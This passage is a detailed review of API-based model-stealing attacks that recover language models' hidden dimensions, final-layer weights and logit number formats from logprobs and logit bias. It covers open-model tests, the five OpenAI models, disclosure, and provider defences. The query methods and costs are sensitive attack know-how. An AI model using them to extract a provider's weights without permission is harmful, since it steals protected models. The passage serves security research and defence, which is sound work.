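Chen and Gong also extracted the last layer of TinyStories-260K, a model with about 260,000 parameters, a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. They used only the chosen tokens and did not give the extraction program the width. For each prompt, binary search found the gaps between the top token's logit and the other 511, and the rounding method found one actual logit. Singular value decomposition then gave the width, and it gave the matrix W up to an unknown invertible matrix.

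The extraction took about 14,300 token decisions per prompt, where a decision is one token chosen under one set of biases. Finding the gaps took around 98% of these, at about 27 per token, and finding the shared constant took about 260. The procedure correctly found a width of 64 with 72 prompts, but with 64 or fewer it either found the wrong width or was inconclusive. In three separate runs with 96 or 192 prompts, the recovered layer differed from the real one by at most four parts in a million after the researchers had aligned the two.

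Binary search recovers nearly all of the layer in this result. The rounding method adds the shared constant, which supplies only the average row of W. That row accounts for 64 of the layer's 32,768 numbers and has no effect on the model's ordinary probabilities. At d = 4,096 and v = 100,000, it would account for 4,096 of about 410 million numbers. Still, the rounding method proves that token-only access can reveal something that can't be learned even from a full list of exact probabilities.

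Binary search also makes the attack hard to scale. At 27 queries per token, a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 2.7 million queries for each prompt, and a model with d = 4,096 would need more than 4,096 prompts. The balanced method would considerably reduce the number of queries, but Chen and Gong did not use it.

### Unstable logits

All of these recoveries took place on servers the researchers controlled, with settings that kept the logits fixed between queries. Commercial services may not keep them fixed, because many process several requests in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the arithmetic rounds. On two small Pythia models, Chen and Gong found that changing the batch size moved the logits by up to five times the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. The chosen tokens stayed the same when there was no bias, but the rounding method depends on differences as small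 as one such step. The method succeeded for all 16 prompts at batch sizes of 1 and 4, but for 15 of them the two sizes gave different logits. If the batch size changed during a search, there would be no single correct set of logits to recover.

Occasional wrong answers about fixed logits are easier to handle. Chen and Gong simulated an API that returned the wrong one of the two tokens 10% of the time. Asking each question once recovered only 17 of 2,520 cases. Repeating each question until one answer had a clear enough lead recovered 2,502, at an average of 243 queries each. This works only if the errors are independent, because repetition doesn't help when the same disturbance affects every answer.

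### Subtracting the maximum first

To fix this, Chen and Gong propose subtracting the highest logit from all the logits before adding any bias. Both (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) then become (0, −2), so every later calculation is the same for both, including its rounding errors. Most software already subtracts a maximum when it computes softmax, to avoid numbers too large to store. But if it does this after adding the biases, the rounding has already revealed the difference.

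They tested the fix on lists of logits that differed only by a constant, using biases designed to expose the difference. Without the fix, the chosen token differed in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons between lists. Subtracting the maximum before adding the biases reduced this number to zero, while subtracting it afterwards left all 2,578 differences.

The fix barely affects ordinary users. It changed none of the chosen tokens in a test with 9,216 random biases. With 3,168 biases that made the top two logits almost equal, it changed 369 of the chosen tokens, and in all of these cases the original software had rounded the two logits to the same value. Providers would have to be more careful with repetition penalties, which make a model less likely to reuse words. Their effect can depend on the size of the logits, so subtracting the maximum first could change it.

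The fix hides only the constant shared by the logits. Binary search can still recover the differences between logits, which are enough to find the hidden dimension. In October 2026, Chen and Gong were preparing to report the leak to the developers of vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

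## Controlled tests on models with public weights

An outsider who measures the hidden dimension of a commercial model has nothing to check the result against. Researchers therefore ran the attack on models with public weights, where they knew the right answer. In most of these tests they read the full logits directly instead of extracting them through an API, so they tested the linear algebra but not the query methods.

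### Six models of known width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* gives results for two models each from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families.

| Model | True d | Recovered d | Error in W | Random weights' error, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 | 50 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 | 33 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 | 670 |
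| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 | 500 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 | 250 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 | 400 |

The recovered dimension is within 1 of the true one for every model except GPT-2 Small.

The attack recovers W only up to an unknown invertible matrix, so the researchers had to align the recovered layer with the true one before comparing them. They used least squares to find the d-by-d matrix that brought the two closest, then took the root-mean-square difference between the entries. The weights of a randomly initialised model differ from the true ones by about 0.02. The researchers describe this as 100 to 500 times the attack's error, but the figures in their paper give a wider range, from 33 to about 670.

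The alignment step is unlikely to produce a false match, even though it adjusts millions of numbers to make the match as close as possible, because W has many more rows than columns. The risk is greatest for LLaMA 65B, whose W has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Even there, aligning a random matrix would typically reduce the error by only about 14%, whereas the attack's error is 400 times smaller than that of random weights.

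Chen and Gong ruled out this problem more directly when they extracted the last layer of TinyStories-260K from chosen tokens alone. They fitted the alignment on 256 of the layer's 512 rows, and the error on the other 256 was at most 0.0000012. They could also use the recovered layer to calculate a new prompt's logits from the measured gaps between them, with an error of less than 0.000004. Doubling the number of extraction prompts from 96 to 192 more than halved the relative error in W, which supports the advice to collect more than d outputs.

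### The drop in the singular values

The results for Pythia-1.4B matched the proof's prediction. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were substantial, and beyond 2,048 the number of substantial values stopped growing. In a plot of the ratios between neighbouring values, the drop appears as a single sharp spike at position 2,047.

The paper doesn't explain why the spike comes one position early. One possible cause is LayerNorm, which both Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL use. If its learned bias moves the hidden vectors only slightly off their (d − 1)-dimensional space, the last singular value is small and the largest ratio can come just before it. However, Pythia-6.9B also uses LayerNorm, and its estimate was the correct 4,096.

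Finlayson and colleagues independently checked several smaller Pythia models, with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024. They used a different single token as each prompt and converted the model's probabilities into centred logits. In every model, the singular values dropped exactly at the hidden dimension, d. An attacker therefore doesn't need long or carefully chosen prompts to produce hidden vectors that span all d dimensions.

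### Why GPT-2 Small looks narrower than it is

The researchers investigated the attack's estimate of 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small by applying singular value decomposition directly to the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts. These vectors also had only 757 noticeable directions, so the attack had correctly measured the number that reached the last layer. When the researchers ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest.

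Higher precision helps because rounding hides small variations. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring numbers are 0.5 apart in the 16-bit format BF16, about 0.000008 apart in 32-bit arithmetic and about a hundred-trillionth apart in 64-bit arithmetic. (The paper is inconsistent about which format produced the 757. Its table of results lists GPT-2 Small as a 32-bit model, but the caption for the hidden vectors gives the default as BF16.)

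The attack measures a model's effective rank, the number of directions in which its outputs vary noticeably more than the rounding error. This number can be smaller than the hidden dimension in the model's design.

An outsider can often correct a small error by assuming that the designers chose a round number for the width. Rounding every estimate in the table to the nearest multiple of 64 gives the true width for all six models. Ellis and colleagues round to multiples of 128, which would correct the estimate for GPT-2 Small but change the one for GPT-2 XL from 1,599 to 1,536, when the true width is 1,600. Their method works without logit bias, but its average error on 32 open models is 23%.

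The paper says that Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, also observed very small singular values at the end of the spectrum. But Cancedda studied LLaMA 2 and decomposed W, not the hidden vectors. In the 13-billion-parameter version, W has one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. A direction can be weak in the outputs because W barely amplifies it or because the hidden vectors barely vary along it. GPT-2 Small's missing directions are due to the hidden vectors.

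A weak direction can still be important to the model. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each text, Xu took the part of the final hidden vector that lay in the 5% of directions that W amplifies least, and replaced it with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The weakest directions contain a large share of the difference between the model's two leading candidates for the next token, and a small change in that difference can reverse their order.

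An attacker who drops the last few directions may therefore get nearly all the logits right but still reproduce the model's output tokens poorly. This may not apply to the 11 directions missing from GPT-2 Small, because the hidden vectors barely vary along them.

### Models stored in 8 or 4 bits

To test whether rounding in quantised models hides the drop in the singular values, the 2024 researchers compared the usual 16-bit version of Llama-7B with versions quantised to 8 and 4 bits, using up to 8,192 queries for each. They found no meaningful differences, and all three versions gave the same hidden dimension after the same number of queries.

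The paper suggests that quantisation adds too little noise to matter, since it generally has little effect on a model's performance. Quantisation also preserves the structure that limits the rank of the outputs. Rounding the entries of W changes the matrix slightly but leaves it with d columns, and rounding the earlier layers changes the hidden vectors slightly but leaves their length at d. The outputs are still the product of the two, so their rank is still at most d. Noise added to the logits themselves, a possible defence, would not preserve this structure.

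The test covered only one model, and it measured the hidden dimension but not the error in the recovered weights.

### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

The same 2024 paper also tested whether outputs reveal which normalisation method a model uses. Subtracting one prompt's logits from all the others should lower the rank by one with LayerNorm but not with RMSNorm. For example, suppose the hidden dimension is 3, and LayerNorm subtracts each hidden vector's average entry, rescales the vectors to equal length, and adds a bias of (1, 0, 0). Before LayerNorm adds the bias, each vector's entries sum to 0, so the vectors lie in a plane through the origin. The bias shifts them to a parallel plane that doesn't contain the origin, so they can span all three dimensions. Subtracting one vector from the others cancels the bias, and the differences span at most two dimensions. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the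 average, so the differences can still span three.

| Prompt | Before the bias | After the bias | After subtracting prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −1) | – |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 2) |

Without the bias, the entries of each vector add up to zero, so the vectors have rank 2. Adding the bias raises the rank to 3. Subtracting prompt 1's vector from the others cancels the bias, so the entries add up to zero again and the rank returns to 2.

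An outsider sees logits instead of hidden vectors, but multiplying by W preserves these ranks, so the d-th singular value of a real model with LayerNorm should collapse after the subtraction. According to Xu's analysis of the final layers, LayerNorm should leave 511 directions in the Pythia model of width 512 and 4,095 in the one of width 4,096, while Llama-3.1-8B, which uses RMSNorm, should keep all 4,096.

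The method always worked on models that ran in 32-bit arithmetic, but at lower precision the researchers had to subtract the average logits over all the prompts instead of the logits for a single prompt. It also helped to calculate this average in the lower precision before switching to 64-bit arithmetic for the decomposition.

| Model | Does the d-th singular value drop? | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
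| GPT-2 | Yes | LayerNorm |
| Pythia | Yes | LayerNorm |
| LLaMA | No | RMSNorm |
| Gopher-7B | No | RMSNorm |
| OpenAI ada | Yes | LayerNorm |
| OpenAI babbage | Yes | LayerNorm |

The test included Gopher-7B to rule out another explanation. None of the open models with RMSNorm that the researchers knew of used bias terms, so the drop might have indicated biases rather than LayerNorm. Gopher-7B combines RMSNorm with biases, and its d-th singular value did not drop. Its developers have published its architecture but not its weights.

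For the commercial models ada and babbage, the researchers used logprobs they had already collected through OpenAI's API. The result matches what outsiders would expect, since almost all of GPT-3's architecture came from GPT-2. The researchers could not test the GPT-3.5 models because they had deleted the logprobs from those models for security reasons before they thought of the test.

### Rankings without scores

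In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less information, only the order in which Pythia-70M ranked its 50,304 tokens. They replaced each logit with its position in the ranking, subtracted the average position, and decomposed the resulting matrix as before. The singular values still dropped sharply right after the 512th, and 512 is the model's true hidden dimension.

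This is surprising, because turning scores into positions is not a linear operation and the softmax bottleneck doesn't limit the rank of the result. The explanation comes from statistics. If two tokens' logits follow a joint normal distribution across prompts with correlation ρ, the correlation between their positions in the ranking is approximately

(6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

For ρ = 0.1 this gives 0.096, and for ρ = 0.5 it gives 0.483. The correlations between positions are therefore only slightly weaker than those between logits, and their pattern contains the low-dimensional structure. The argument also requires each token's logit to vary by about the same amount across prompts. This was close to true for most of Pythia-70M's tokens, but the normal distribution was only a rough fit.

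The last layer recovered from rankings was much less accurate than one recovered from logits. Accuracy improved with more rankings, and synthetic hidden vectors drawn from a normal distribution gave better results than real ones. But the best recovered layer and the true layer could produce almost none of the same rankings. Partial rankings gave even worse results. The attacker needed the order of about the top 16,000 tokens to recover a layer that was closer to the true one than the last layer of a sister model trained on similar data was. An API that shows the order of only the top 20 tokens is therefore safe from this attack.

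### From open models to commercial APIs

These tests show that the method is correct for models of widely varying widths that end in a single matrix and a softmax. However, a researcher running an open model can get as many full outputs as their computing resources allow. Collecting 8,192 complete lists of logits from LLaMA 7B through an API, at four tokens per query, would take about 65 million queries, or four and a half days of continuous use at 10,000 queries a minute.

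The open models also gave consistent outputs because the researchers controlled the hardware and settings. Inconsistent outputs from a commercial API can add false dimensions to the count.

A provider could also disguise the width, for example by adding dimensions to the last layer that contain only noise. The singular values would then drop just as sharply but in the wrong place, and an outsider could not rule this out without confirmation from the provider.

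## Tests on commercial models

Only the provider of a commercial model can verify whether an attack's result is correct. OpenAI verified results for five of its models in early 2024, and these are the best-supported results from any live service.

### Five OpenAI models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports attacks on five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024. Ada, babbage and babbage-002 were small, cheap models, and the other two were versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model family that ChatGPT used at the time. The researchers chose these five because they had advance permission to attack them and could not get it for any other commercial model.

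The researchers used the reference-token method with forced repetition, which was the most precise of their methods and needed the fewest queries. They tested the other methods only on logits they already knew, because running those on the live service too would have made the experiment much more expensive.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries and cost to find it | Queries and cost for the whole last layer | Error in W |
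|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | under 20 million, $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | under 40 million, $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million, $2 | estimate: under 4 million, $12 | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million, $200 | estimate: under 400 million, $2,000 | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million, $800 | estimate: under 400 million, $8,000 | – |

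(The 4 million queries for babbage-002's whole layer are probably a misprint for 40 million, since every other model needs ten times as many queries for the layer as for the dimension.)

The researchers recovered complete last layers only from ada and babbage, for $16 in total. If both models used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, these layers contain about 154 million weights, recovered up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. The paper's main text misleadingly reports that both attacks worked on all five models. According to the notes to the results table, the researchers did not run the layer attack on the other three, to keep the weights secure, and only estimated its cost. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo is one of these estimates, and it applies to the cheaper of the two versions.

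To measure the error in W, they aligned each recovered layer with the real one, as they had for the open models. The errors are about 30 to 40 times smaller than those of random weights. They are similar to the errors for the two GPT-2 models, but several times larger than those for Pythia and LLaMA.

OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions. The researchers published the first three because OpenAI had deprecated those models, and withheld the other two at the company's request. Readers cannot infer the withheld dimensions from the query counts in the table. Even at four logits per query, 400 million queries would cover 16,000 full lists of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the query counts rule out only extremely wide models.

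One of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the confirmation isn't fully independent. But a company has little to gain from falsely confirming that outsiders measured its secret models correctly.

The published numbers also show that product names are a poor guide to architecture. Babbage-002 is newer than babbage, but its hidden dimension is a quarter smaller. Before the attack, outsiders could only guess at the sizes of such models, for example by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes were public.

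### The missing result for PaLM-2

The abstract of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* mentions Google's PaLM-2 alongside ChatGPT, and in a blog post with the same title, the researchers say it was possible to steal part of either model. But neither document gives a hidden dimension, a cost or an error for PaLM-2. The researchers had no advance permission to attack it, even though most of them worked at Google DeepMind. In their impact statement, they say they sent advance copies of the paper to every company that might be affected, including unnamed companies for which they were "unable to precisely verify" the attack.

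The evidence that PaLM-2 was vulnerable comes from its API, which offered the features the attack needs and which Google changed after the researchers' warning. The attack doesn't depend on anything specific to OpenAI's models, so it would probably have worked on PaLM-2. It is unknown how much it would have cost and whether Google's servers gave consistent enough answers. The cost and the consistency of answers are also unknown for GPT-4, which the paper also lists as vulnerable without reporting a result.

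### An independent attempt on gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues attacked gpt-3.5-turbo without help from OpenAI and published their estimate of its hidden dimension. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 lists of next-token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The singular values dropped sharply between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

OpenAI's API kept giving Finlayson and colleagues different answers to the same query, so they used their correction for answers that come from several copies of the model. The other group doesn't seem to have had this problem, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it may have had access to a more stable version of the service.

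The correction also makes the attack more expensive. Their abstract gives a cost of under $1,000 for learning about gpt-3.5-turbo, which matches their estimates for the simpler methods. 6,000 outputs would cost about $4,000 at their estimated price for the corrected method with four copies of the model.

The two groups also tested different versions of the model. Even if OpenAI released the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 could be different.

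### 4,096 or 4,608?

Finlayson and colleagues think the true hidden dimension is most likely 4,096 rather than the measured value, because corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent dimension and designers usually choose a power of two or a sum of powers of two. They mention 4,608 (4,096 + 512) as the other plausible value.

The first reason is valid but limited. In the toy model with d = 2, the logits for prompt 3 are (2, −1, 1, 5). If a faulty query changed the last logit from 5 to 6, the singular values of the three-prompt logit matrix would change from 8.95, 3.99 and 0 to 9.42, 4.27 and 0.22. The rank would rise to 3, although the model has two hidden dimensions.

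But for the true value to be 4,096, between 504 and 554 of the outputs, or 8% to 9% of the total, would have to be corrupted in this way. The errors would also have to be fairly large. In the toy example, the false singular value is about 20 times smaller than the smallest real one, so a plot would show one drop after the real values and another after the false one. Finlayson and colleagues report a single drop, near 4,600, but small errors in 504 outputs should also have left a visible drop at 4,096, unless the model's smallest real singular values were as small as the false ones.

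The second reason is weaker. Every whole number is a sum of powers of two, so the rule is only meaningful if it is limited to sums of a few large powers. Even then it has many exceptions, including GPT-2 XL, with a hidden dimension of 1,600, and both gpt-oss models, with 2,880. These dimensions are all multiples of 64, however. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 64 gave the right answer for all six open models in the controlled tests, and the only multiple of 64 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608.

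*Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a different argument for 4,608, based on hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) multiplies large matrices by dividing the result into tiles and assigning each tile to one of its processing units. Nvidia's A100, a common chip for running language models, has 108 of these units, and both 108 and 4,608 are divisible by 9. If each tile is 128 numbers wide, a matrix of width 4,608 is 36 tiles across, so three rows of tiles occupy all 108 units. A matrix of width 4,096 is 32 tiles across, so three rows leave 12 units idle. The post gives about even odds that 4,608 is the true value. The argument depends on OpenAI having designed the model for the A100, and the advantage varies with the number of rows of tiles.

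On the published evidence, 4,608 looks like the better guess, because 4,096 would fit the measurement only if a specific number of outputs, in the hundreds, were corrupted, and nobody has observed that. Still, the API was noisy enough that some corruption probably raised the measured dimension, though unused directions, like the 11 in GPT-2 Small, would lower it. The paper's abstract gives the hidden dimension as about 4,096, which readers could mistake for the measured result.

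### From the hidden dimension to the number of parameters

Finlayson and colleagues also estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo has around 7 billion parameters. They reason that most known transformers with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about this size, and that a very different size would make the network unusually narrow or wide for its depth, which isn't known to work well.

Calculating a model's number of parameters from its hidden dimension also requires the number of layers, which the attack doesn't reveal. The LessWrong post gives a rough rule that an ordinary transformer's number of parameters is about 10 times the number of layers times the square of the hidden dimension.

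| Hidden dimension | With 32 layers | With 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.4 billion | 10.7 billion |
| 4,608 | 6.8 billion | 13.6 billion |

Using a hidden dimension of 4,608 instead of 4,096 raises the parameter estimate by about a quarter, and doubling the number of layers doubles it. The rule is approximate. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, it gives 5.4 billion parameters instead of about 7 billion.

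Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture-of-experts design would be a bigger problem for the estimate. In an ordinary transformer, every layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately and holds most of the layer's weights. A mixture-of-experts model has alternative versions of this block, called experts. They all take in and output vectors of the same length, so adding experts increases the number of parameters without changing the hidden dimension.

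Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, of which 5.6 billion are in its feed-forward blocks. Replacing each block with eight experts of the same size raises the total to 1.4 + 8 × 5.6 = 46.2 billion, close to the 46.7 billion of Mixtral 8×7B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096. If each token passes through two experts, the model uses 1.4 + 2 × 5.6 = 12.6 billion parameters per token, called its active parameters. The estimate of 7 billion would be too low even for these.

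According to the LessWrong post, gpt-3.5-turbo is probably a mixture of experts with three or four times 7 billion parameters in total, or 21 to 28 billion. The number of experts is also a guess, because it can't be determined by analyzing the last layer. Earlier estimates of the model's size were mostly above 7 billion too. Finlayson and colleagues dismiss these as hearsay, but add that OpenAI may have changed the model's size over time, since it updated the model regularly and the cost of running it fell.

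The estimate of 7 billion parameters is reasonable if the model has an ordinary design and a typical number of layers, but there is no public evidence for either. The estimate is therefore much less certain than that of the hidden dimension.

### How the researchers disclosed the attack

In December 2023, the group that had OpenAI's permission warned every company whose service it knew was vulnerable. It also shared the attack with several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case someone found a variant that worked on them. Anthropic's API, for example, was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias.

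The researchers then waited 90 days, the usual time in computer security for companies to fix a flaw before the public learns about it. Google restricted its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers had deleted all the data from the attack by the time the paper came out later that month.

This made the work safer but harder to check, because nobody else can examine the layers recovered from ada and babbage or repeat the attack on the original service. The deletion also ruled out the later normalisation test on the GPT-3.5 models.

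Carlini and colleagues defended publishing by arguing that the flaw existed whether or not they wrote about it, and that it was simple enough for malicious attackers to find. Another group, Finlayson and colleagues, was already using the flaw before it was made public, and finished collecting data on 19 February, 13 days before OpenAI's fix.

Finlayson and colleagues were less concerned about the danger, pointing out that a competitor who learns a model's hidden dimension still lacks the training data, human feedback and many engineering decisions behind the model. The most harmful consequence they could identify was that copying gpt-3.5-turbo from its full outputs would become about 25 times cheaper.

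### Number formats from 20 logprobs

Researchers continued to measure commercial models after the restrictions of March 2024. At ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues, including two members of the group that attacked ada and babbage, presented a method that needs no logit bias. It uses 20 logprobs from a single API call to identify the number format of a model's logits.

The formats differ in how finely they can represent a number.

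| Format | Bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (two versions) | 8 | 0.125 or 0.25 |

A model may compute its logits in a low-precision format, but the software usually converts them to FP32 before subtracting a constant to get the logprobs. Because that constant can be any FP32 number, the logprobs no longer look low-precision.

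As a simplified example, suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.25, and a model with three tokens gives them logits of 2.25, 1 and −0.5. The constant subtracted from each logit is 2.5504, so the logprobs are −0.3004, −1.5504 and −3.0504, none of which is a multiple of 0.25. Adding 2.5504 to all three turns them back into multiples of 0.25, while adding 2.6 gives 2.2996, 1.0496 and −0.4504, which are not. If adding some constant turns every logprob into a value the format can store, the logits almost certainly came from that format.

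Real formats have uneven grids, because the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. The method therefore has to search for the constant:

1. Start with the coarsest format and list all the numbers it can represent. BF16, for example, has 65,536.
2. Assume that the first logprob came from each of these numbers in turn. Each assumption gives one candidate for the constant.
3. Add each candidate to the other 19 logprobs, and reject it if any result is more than 0.00001 away from a number in the format. This tolerance allows for FP32 rounding errors.
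4. If a candidate survives, report the format. Otherwise, move on to the next finer one.
5. If no coarser format fits, report FP32.

This search takes milliseconds, whereas trying every possible FP32 constant would take hours. More than one constant can remain after the search, so the method can identify the format without recovering the logits.

False matches are unlikely when the formats differ a lot. A random BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the coarser version of FP8, because five more of its bits have to be zero. The chance that 20 independent numbers all fit is about 1 in 10³⁰. The two versions of FP8 are harder to tell apart because the values they can represent are so similar. In a test on the open model GPT-Neo-125M, with logits rounded to known formats, the method misidentified one version of FP8 as the other 11% of the time.

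They then sent 100 simple prompts, such as requests to count or add two numbers, to each of ten commercial models.

| Detected format | Prompts out of 100 that gave this result | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, and both Gemini 2.0 models (Flash and Flash-Lite) |
| BF16 | 100 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |
| BF16 | 98 | GPT-4.1 nano |
| BF16 | 97 | GPT-4o |

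OpenAI seems to have switched from FP32 to BF16 logits between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. This may reflect a move to lower-precision computing on newer chips, which handle BF16 directly.

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results. Sets of 20 logprobs are very unlikely to fit BF16 repeatedly by chance, but the method reports FP32 whenever no other format fits. If a provider computed its logits in BF16 and then adjusted them in FP32, for example by applying a penalty for repeated words, the results could be values that BF16 cannot represent, and the method would report FP32. It would also report FP32 if a provider used a format outside the researchers' list. So Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4 may have used a coarser format somewhere in the calculation.

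No provider has confirmed these results, and they cover only the logits. The weights, or the numbers in earlier layers, could be in a different format. A provider could defeat the method by adding random noise to the logprobs or by not returning them. The researchers note that the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs.

### No later extraction of a hidden dimension or layer

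Researchers have kept developing these attacks since 2024, but Finlayson and colleagues (in their 2025 work on ellipsoids), Chen and Gong, and Ellis and colleagues all tested their extraction methods on models with public weights.

Ellis and colleagues' July 2026 survey of earlier work lists only the two March 2024 papers as having recovered a hidden dimension from a commercial API. It also includes a 2026 method by Li that estimates a model's total number of parameters from how many obscure facts it can reproduce. That method relies on a statistical comparison with open models of known size and doesn't recover any part of the network. The published evidence from live services on recovering the hidden dimension and last layer still consists of the tests on five OpenAI models and the separate attempt on gpt-3.5-turbo, all from before OpenAI restricted its API.

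## API changes by providers and other defences

In March 2024, OpenAI blocked the cheap form of the attack but kept the two features it used. Customers can still add biases to logits and, on some models, request logprobs. But the API now calculates the logprobs before it adds the biases, so customers can no longer use a bias to bring a hidden token into the returned list.

The model with three tokens has logits of 5, 2 and −1, and its API returns the top two logprobs. Before the change, a bias of 10 on the third token made the API return −0.019 for that token and −4.019 for the first, which was enough to work out the gap between their original logits. Now the API returns −0.051 for the first token and −3.051 for the second, whatever the bias. With the bias of 10, it still outputs the third token but doesn't return its logprob.

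### The record of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI stops returning logprobs for the tokens of a prompt |
| 15 December 2023 | OpenAI adds logprobs to its Chat Completions API |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI stops logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs |
| By 4 March 2024 | OpenAI raises the maximum number of top logprobs from 5 to 20 |
| June 2024 | Microsoft adds logprobs to its own service for OpenAI's models |

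The 2023 change involved echo, an option that repeats the prompt in the response. When customers used it with logprobs, a single query returned a separate list of log probabilities for every position in the prompt. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, OpenAI banned this combination but still allowed each option alone. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) goes back to October 2023 and has no entry for the ban, so the ban may have come earlier that year.

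According to its changelog, OpenAI added logprobs to Chat Completions, the interface for its chat models, in the same month that Carlini and colleagues warned the company about their attack.

OpenAI left the change of 3 March 2024 out of its changelog, whose only two entries for that month are about the Assistants API. Developers noticed the change because their programs stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user traced the problem to 3 March and found that biases still influenced the chosen token but not the logprobs. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to 4 March and noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs. The blog post *llm api probs*, which explains how to rebuild full distributions, now opens with a notice that OpenAI's change has made its methods useless.

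A forum user gave the likely reason in *Logit_bias not working as expected*: the old behaviour had let researchers explore the whole vocabulary and determine model parameters. The user may have no connection to OpenAI, but Carlini and colleagues also report that the company changed its API in response to their attack.

Without the other change, raising the limit to 20 would have let the reference-token method read 19 new tokens per query instead of 4, cutting the queries needed for a vocabulary of 100,000 from 25,000 to about 5,300. But since biases no longer affect the list, the extra places only show tokens to which the model already gave a high probability.

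Carlini and colleagues write that Google also modified its API, but they don't describe the change. They add that the two companies' measures prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but don't say which effect each company's measures have.

The industry did not abandon logprobs after the two companies responded to the attack. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* lists them as a new feature of the API version dated 1 June 2024, almost three months after the attack became public.

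The March change inconvenienced some legitimate users. The person who traced it had been setting the biases of a few tokens to 100 so that the top logprobs would cover only those tokens. This is a convenient way to compare a model's confidence in, say, the five answers to a multiple-choice question. Another user wanted to exclude certain tokens and sample from the rest.

Both can still do this by hand if all the tokens they need are in the top 20. In the three-token example, the ordinary probabilities are 95.03%, 4.73% and 0.24%. To exclude the first token, a user divides the other two by their sum, 4.97%, and gets about 95% and 5%, as the old API would have reported. But if an answer falls outside the top 20, users can no longer get its probability.

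### What the APIs expose in late 2026

Two papers from 2026 describe current APIs very differently. In July, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most commercial providers return only the logprob of the chosen token and no longer accept logit biases. In October, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues wrote in *What do your logits know?* that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return the top 20 logprobs.

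OpenAI's documentation supports the October paper. According to the API reference, the API still offers up to 20 top logprobs and accepts biases from −100 to 100. The reference says the software adds the biases to the logits before sampling, but doesn't mention that the returned logprobs leave them out.

Not every model supports these features. A later version of the reference, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example, still warns that support for parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. An OpenAI help article likewise says that logit bias works only with "supported" models. Zhang and colleagues, who identified number formats from 20 logprobs, note that the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs.

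OpenAI is also retiring many of the older models that do return logprobs. Zhang and colleagues obtained 20 logprobs from eight OpenAI models. The API reference lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for four of these models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano) and none for the current versions of the other four (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini). OpenAI has also scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the two models whose hidden dimensions Carlini and colleagues withheld, for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

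The October paper's claim about Google fits the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who obtained 20 logprobs per query from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Anthropic has been the most restrictive of the three companies, since it had never offered logit bias before the attack was published.

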